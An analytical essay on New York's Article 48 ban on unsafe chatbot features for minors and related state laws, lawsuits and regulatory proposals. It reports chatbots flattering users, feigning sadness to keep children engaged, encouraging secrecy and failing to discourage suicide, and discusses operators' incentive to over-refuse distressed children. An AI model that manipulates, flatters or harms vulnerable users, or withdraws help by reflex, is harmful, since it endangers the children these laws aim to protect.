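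| Use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Prescriptive |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Outcome |
| Have other companionship or deceptive features that the attorney general bans by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Outcome |
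| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help | Outcome |
| Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | Mixed |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Outcome |

The sorting is rough. A company can comply with the memory rule by deleting old conversations, but many chatbots say "I'm glad that worked," which arguably suggests an emotion, even though no one designed a persona for them. The rule on engagement is mixed because an inspector would need the company's internal documents to know which goal the company had put first.

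All the outcome standards concern what the chatbot says, so the state doesn't have to show that a child came to harm. They also permit no failures, since the definition covers a feature that misbehaves "at any point" in an interaction. The attorney general can therefore prove a breach with one saved conversation. An operator can't prove compliance, because no amount of testing can confirm a failure rate of zero.

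Article 48 covers far more products than New York's 2025 companion law. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, and it exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. Calling a general assistant a productivity tool therefore doesn't exempt it.

The age rule requires an operator to treat users as minors until it has checked their ages. The operator can take a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. It must offer more than one way of checking, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. An operator that runs a proper check but gets a wrong result because the user deceived it has not broken the law, because a "covered minor" is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.

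News reports differ on when New York's ban takes effect. The bill sets the date as 1 January 2027, which Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, also report. An article about the state's AI enforcement unit gave June 2027. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, also found a June date and noted that the governor had attached an approval memo, which might change the start. A delay is possible because New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the next year, but the January date is the law until such an amendment passes.

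Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law does not define a violation, so the maximum penalty depends on what is counted. Suppose an operator has 100,000 users in New York who are children or whose ages it has not checked, and each receives 20 replies a day. If one reply in a million breaks a ban, there are two violations a day, and the maximum penalty is about $18 million a year. If each user who had access to an unsafe feature counts as one violation, the maximum is $2.5 billion. If a stray reply is not a "design feature", the operator owes nothing.

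### The complaint about vagueness

Critics object mainly to the wording. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows AI legislation, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays the Forum's example of a chatbot that replies "I'm proud of you for telling me that" when a child confides in it. Readers might disagree about whether that reply is kindness or illegal flattery.

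The flattery ban became broader as the bill progressed. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), forbade only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, whereas the final text forbids all flattery. But the January version was stricter in other ways, since it would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and would have let injured users sue.

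Some bans are vaguer than others. A chatbot can avoid giving a "personal opinion" about two essay openings by writing that the second is clearer because it names the subject sooner. A ban on flattery is harder to apply because there is no agreed measure of flattery, and two careful graders would often disagree about whether a compliment counts.

Supporters have mostly replied by describing the harm. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user turns away, so that the child feels guilty and stays. James Steyer of Common Sense Media told Yanes that the law bans features that are "dangerous, and even deadly". The harm is a good reason to ban feigned sadness, but an engineer can't tell from these descriptions whether a chatbot may legally say "I'm proud of you".

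The better answer is that the law lets the attorney general write rules to carry it out. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that her office helped write the bill, so the office presumably has examples in mind. Publishing a few dozen sample chatbot replies, marked legal or illegal, would settle many of these questions. Bot Mutiny had found no such rules two days after the signing, and operators have only a few weeks left.

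### Connecticut, and the bill California's governor vetoed

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids operators to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, even if the chatbot has not yet said anything wrong. California's legislature passed a similar ban, AB 1064, in 2025. That bill would have barred operators from offering children a companion unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, or putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

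Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the same day he signed SB 243. He supported AB 1064's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it.

His reading was reasonable if "capable" has its ordinary meaning. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, the grader flagged at least one reply as harmful in nearly half of the conversations with the two safest assistants. Some of those flags were debatable, but any company that has read such research can foresee that its own model will sometimes fail. A court could read "capable" more narrowly by asking whether the harm was foreseeable in normal use and after sensible precautions. Connecticut's ban would then work much like a duty to take reasonable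 care.

A capability test also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous weaknesses. An operator that finds one has produced the best evidence that it was foreseeable. Not looking is a poor defence, because courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, but it leaves fewer documents for an opponent to find. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same reluctance.

Adam's Law, California's eventual response, requires "reasonable measures" against many of the behaviours New York bans outright. Brinsa concludes that a company operating in both states is judged both on whether its process was sound and on what its chatbot said to a particular child.

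### Lawsuits as outcome rules

In a lawsuit, a court applies an outcome rule after an injury by asking whether the company should have prevented it. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025. Character.AI and Google settled several families' cases in January 2026, so in those cases no jury decided whether the chatbots were to blame and no appeals court ruled on the law.

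The lawsuits probably still changed conduct. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, while those cases were pending and before any state's protocol law had much time to work. The company also faced criticism from the public and scrutiny from regulators, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change.

States have brought their own cases, mostly under consumer protection laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of preying on children. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October. Levy reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they say the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage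 suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

A state that alleges deception generally has to show only that the company made a misleading claim that mattered to consumers, while a family must connect the product to one person's death. The FTC first brought Facebook under an order by alleging deception.

States may be able to base deception claims on the protocols that SB 243 makes operators publish, a use the legislature may not have planned. A published protocol is a promise to customers. If CHAI's page says that a user who expresses an intention to self-harm will see a crisis notice, and testers find that the notice often fails to appear, a state could call the page deceptive without proving any injury. This gives operators' lawyers a reason to keep the published version vague.

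### A safety protocol as evidence

Records from a protocol can help either side in a lawsuit. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet nobody ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be correct. If so, OpenAI detected the danger and made referrals, as the companion laws now require, while the conversations continued.

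An operator that ignores its protocol is in a worse legal position than one that follows a protocol that fails. Suppose the written procedure sends a user's third crisis message to a human reviewer, but the operator has left the reviewer's job vacant since spring. The document then shows that the company knew what to do and didn't do it. In many states, a jury may treat this lapse as evidence, but not proof, of negligence. New York's highest court has held, however, that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

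New York courts generally treat the breach of a specific duty in a state safety law as negligence in itself if the law aimed to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A missing crisis referral might qualify under the 2025 law, but a weak filter probably would not, because a duty to make "reasonable efforts" is hardly specific. Families might therefore be able to use the statute to support a negligence claim even though it gives them no right to sue under it. A court could still refuse to allow this because the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

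Obeying the law does not usually protect a company in the same way. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of due care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Article 48 has no clause making compliance a defence, and SB 243 states that its duties add to those under other laws.

Utah regulates mental-health chatbots separately and takes the opposite approach. Under a 2025 law, a supplier has a defence to certain claims if it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state, kept records of how it developed the product, and was following the policy at the time. The defence rewards documentation, and the last condition excludes abandoned policies. But a supplier can faithfully follow a poor policy. Edelman found that judges accepted employers' grievance procedures without asking whether they worked, and a defence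 like Utah's could turn that practice into law. Legislators could reduce the risk by also requiring a measured result, such as a minimum detection rate on tests that the supplier did not write.

### Approval before sale, and recalls

In May 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a proposal that would require a regulator to approve a companion before the public could use it, and let the regulator recall it if it later proved dangerous. This would shift the burden of proof from the state, which has to catch a bad reply under Article 48, to the company, which would have to show that its product is safe enough to release.

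The regulator would need to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose it requires 299 crisis conversations without a failure, the number needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass 97 times out of 100, since

0.9999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.97.

If the same chatbot had as many users in crisis as ChatGPT, about 1.2 million a week, it would still fail about 120 people every week. Approval can keep out the worst products, but rare failures will appear only once people use them, which is the argument for a power to recall products.

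If every new version needs approval, repairs have to wait too. If an improvement that would halve those 120 weekly failures is delayed for eight weeks, 480 failures will occur that the company knew how to prevent. The Food and Drug Administration has faced this problem with medical devices that use AI, and it lets manufacturers get advance approval for a described set of future changes. A regulator of AI companions could do the same for crisis filters and require a new review when the underlying model changes.

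Recalling software is faster than recalling meat. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it. OpenAI noticed the problem and chose to withdraw the update itself, but a regulator with the power to order a return to the previous version could act about as fast if operators kept old versions ready.

A recall can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of its Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. An order that shuts down a companion overnight would affect the users who rely on it most. Restoring an earlier version, or giving users notice and a way to export their conversations, would usually be safer than an overnight shutdown.

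### Free speech

Output rules face a more direct First Amendment objection than the compelled risk assessments in California's children's law, because output rules forbid particular words. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, most of Article 48 restricts speech by its content and would have to survive strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court required evidence that the games caused harm, and studies showing a correlation were not enough. Research on companions currently shows correlation but not causation either.

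Some of the twelve bans would be more likely to survive in court than others. States have long had more freedom to keep sexual material from children, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under a less demanding test. Judges would take the interest behind the ban on promoting suicide seriously, though the word "facilitate" could cover a frank discussion of a novel that deals with suicide. The ban on seeming human is the most likely to be struck down. It covers fictional characters, so a chatbot that plays Juliet for a 15-year-old studying the play appears to break it.

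Hochul made a similar point on 20 November, three weeks after signing Article 48, when she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users about possible errors. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports her concern that the requirement would have applied to artistic or expressive content and might violate free-speech protections. A warning label restricts expression far less than a ban on playing a character. Unlike the vetoed bill, Article 48 protects children, but adults who decline an age check also get the child's version.

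New York's best answer is that Article 48 regulates how a product behaves, not which ideas it conveys. A chatbot may still explain grief to a teenager as long as it doesn't pretend to be grieving. In 2025, the Florida judge in the Setzer case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, but the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. Vague wording makes the law harder to defend because judges require extra clarity in laws that affect speech. If a court struck down some of the bans, the severability clause would keep the others in force.

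The First Amendment also applies to damages claims and approval systems. In 1988 a California appeals court relied partly on it in rejecting a suit by parents who blamed a rock song for their son's suicide. It is easier to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells a person who has described a wish to die than to hold a singer responsible for a song addressed to everyone. Requiring approval before sale is the idea most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because courts are especially hostile to systems that require government permission to speak.

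### Over-blocking and withdrawal

An operator pays for a forbidden reply but pays nothing for refusing to talk. Suppose one reply in 1,000 to a distressed child breaks a ban, and the state catches one breach in 100. The expected penalty is

$25,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = $0.25

per reply, or $7.50 for a conversation of 30 replies. Three such conversations in a month would cost more than a $20 subscription brings in. The cheapest response is to show a crisis number and end the chat. Nepal and colleagues scripted users who refuse exactly that kind of referral, and a child who does the same would then have nobody answering.

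Article 48 may also prevent a chatbot from detecting danger. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help with an essay about saying goodbye, the memory rule appears to forbid the chatbot from using Monday's message to interpret Tuesday's. Colorado's draft rules, by contrast, count signs of suicidal thoughts that recur across separate chats. New York operators could argue that they may still use the earlier message, because Article 48 states that it does not supersede the 2025 law, which requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The attorney general could remove the doubt with a one-sentence rule that exempts safety uses of memory. That rule could also cover a Future of Privacy Forum example, repeated by Brinsa, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts.

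Some companies will prefer to exclude children altogether. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), written in May about an earlier version of the bill, argued that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may restrict tutoring and homework help, according to Brinsa.

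For dedicated companion apps, withdrawal is close to the purpose of Article 48. New York's 2025 law defines a companion partly by its memory of past sessions and its unprompted emotional questions. For children, Article 48 bans those questions and most personal uses of that memory, so a product that fully fits the 2025 definition can hardly be legal for a 14-year-old.

The loss would be greater with general assistants. Yanes cites a RAND study from June in which 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. If the large companies shut minors out, some of those young people will talk to a parent or a friend instead. Others will lie about their age or find a service that ignores New York law, and the companion apps that did worst in the 2026 tests are the most likely substitutes. Large companies can avoid shutting minors out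 by offering a plainer version for children, and the memory and persona rules are cheap to follow. The flattery ban gives them the most reason to stop serving minors, because its limit is unclear.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Bans on outputs avoid the question of causation, but damages claims depend on it. A family generally has to show that the death would more likely than not have been avoided if the company had acted properly. Let r be the risk of suicide among users of a defective chatbot divided by their risk without the defect. If the defect only adds deaths, the share of users' deaths that it caused is

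(r − 1) / r.

This share exceeds one half only if r is greater than 2, that is, if the defect more than doubles the risk. In the earlier example, the chatbot raises expected deaths from 140 to 154, so the defect caused 14 of the 154, or about 9 per cent. If the families had only statistics as evidence, all 154 would lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for the 14 deaths.

Evidence from the individual case can improve a family's chance of winning. A transcript showing that the chatbot discouraged a boy from confiding in his mother on the night he died is much stronger evidence than an average across users. But the company can still point to depression, bullying or earlier attempts, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide. In California, under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot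 argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the family still has to prove that the product caused the harm.

New York's legislators considered a stronger remedy. Under the January version of S9051, if a chatbot encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury. The presumption would have helped families in the cases with the clearest transcripts, and it would have left the company, which holds the test results and logs, to rebut it with evidence. Legislators removed the presumption along with the right to sue, so a New York family still has to prove causation under ordinary negligence law.
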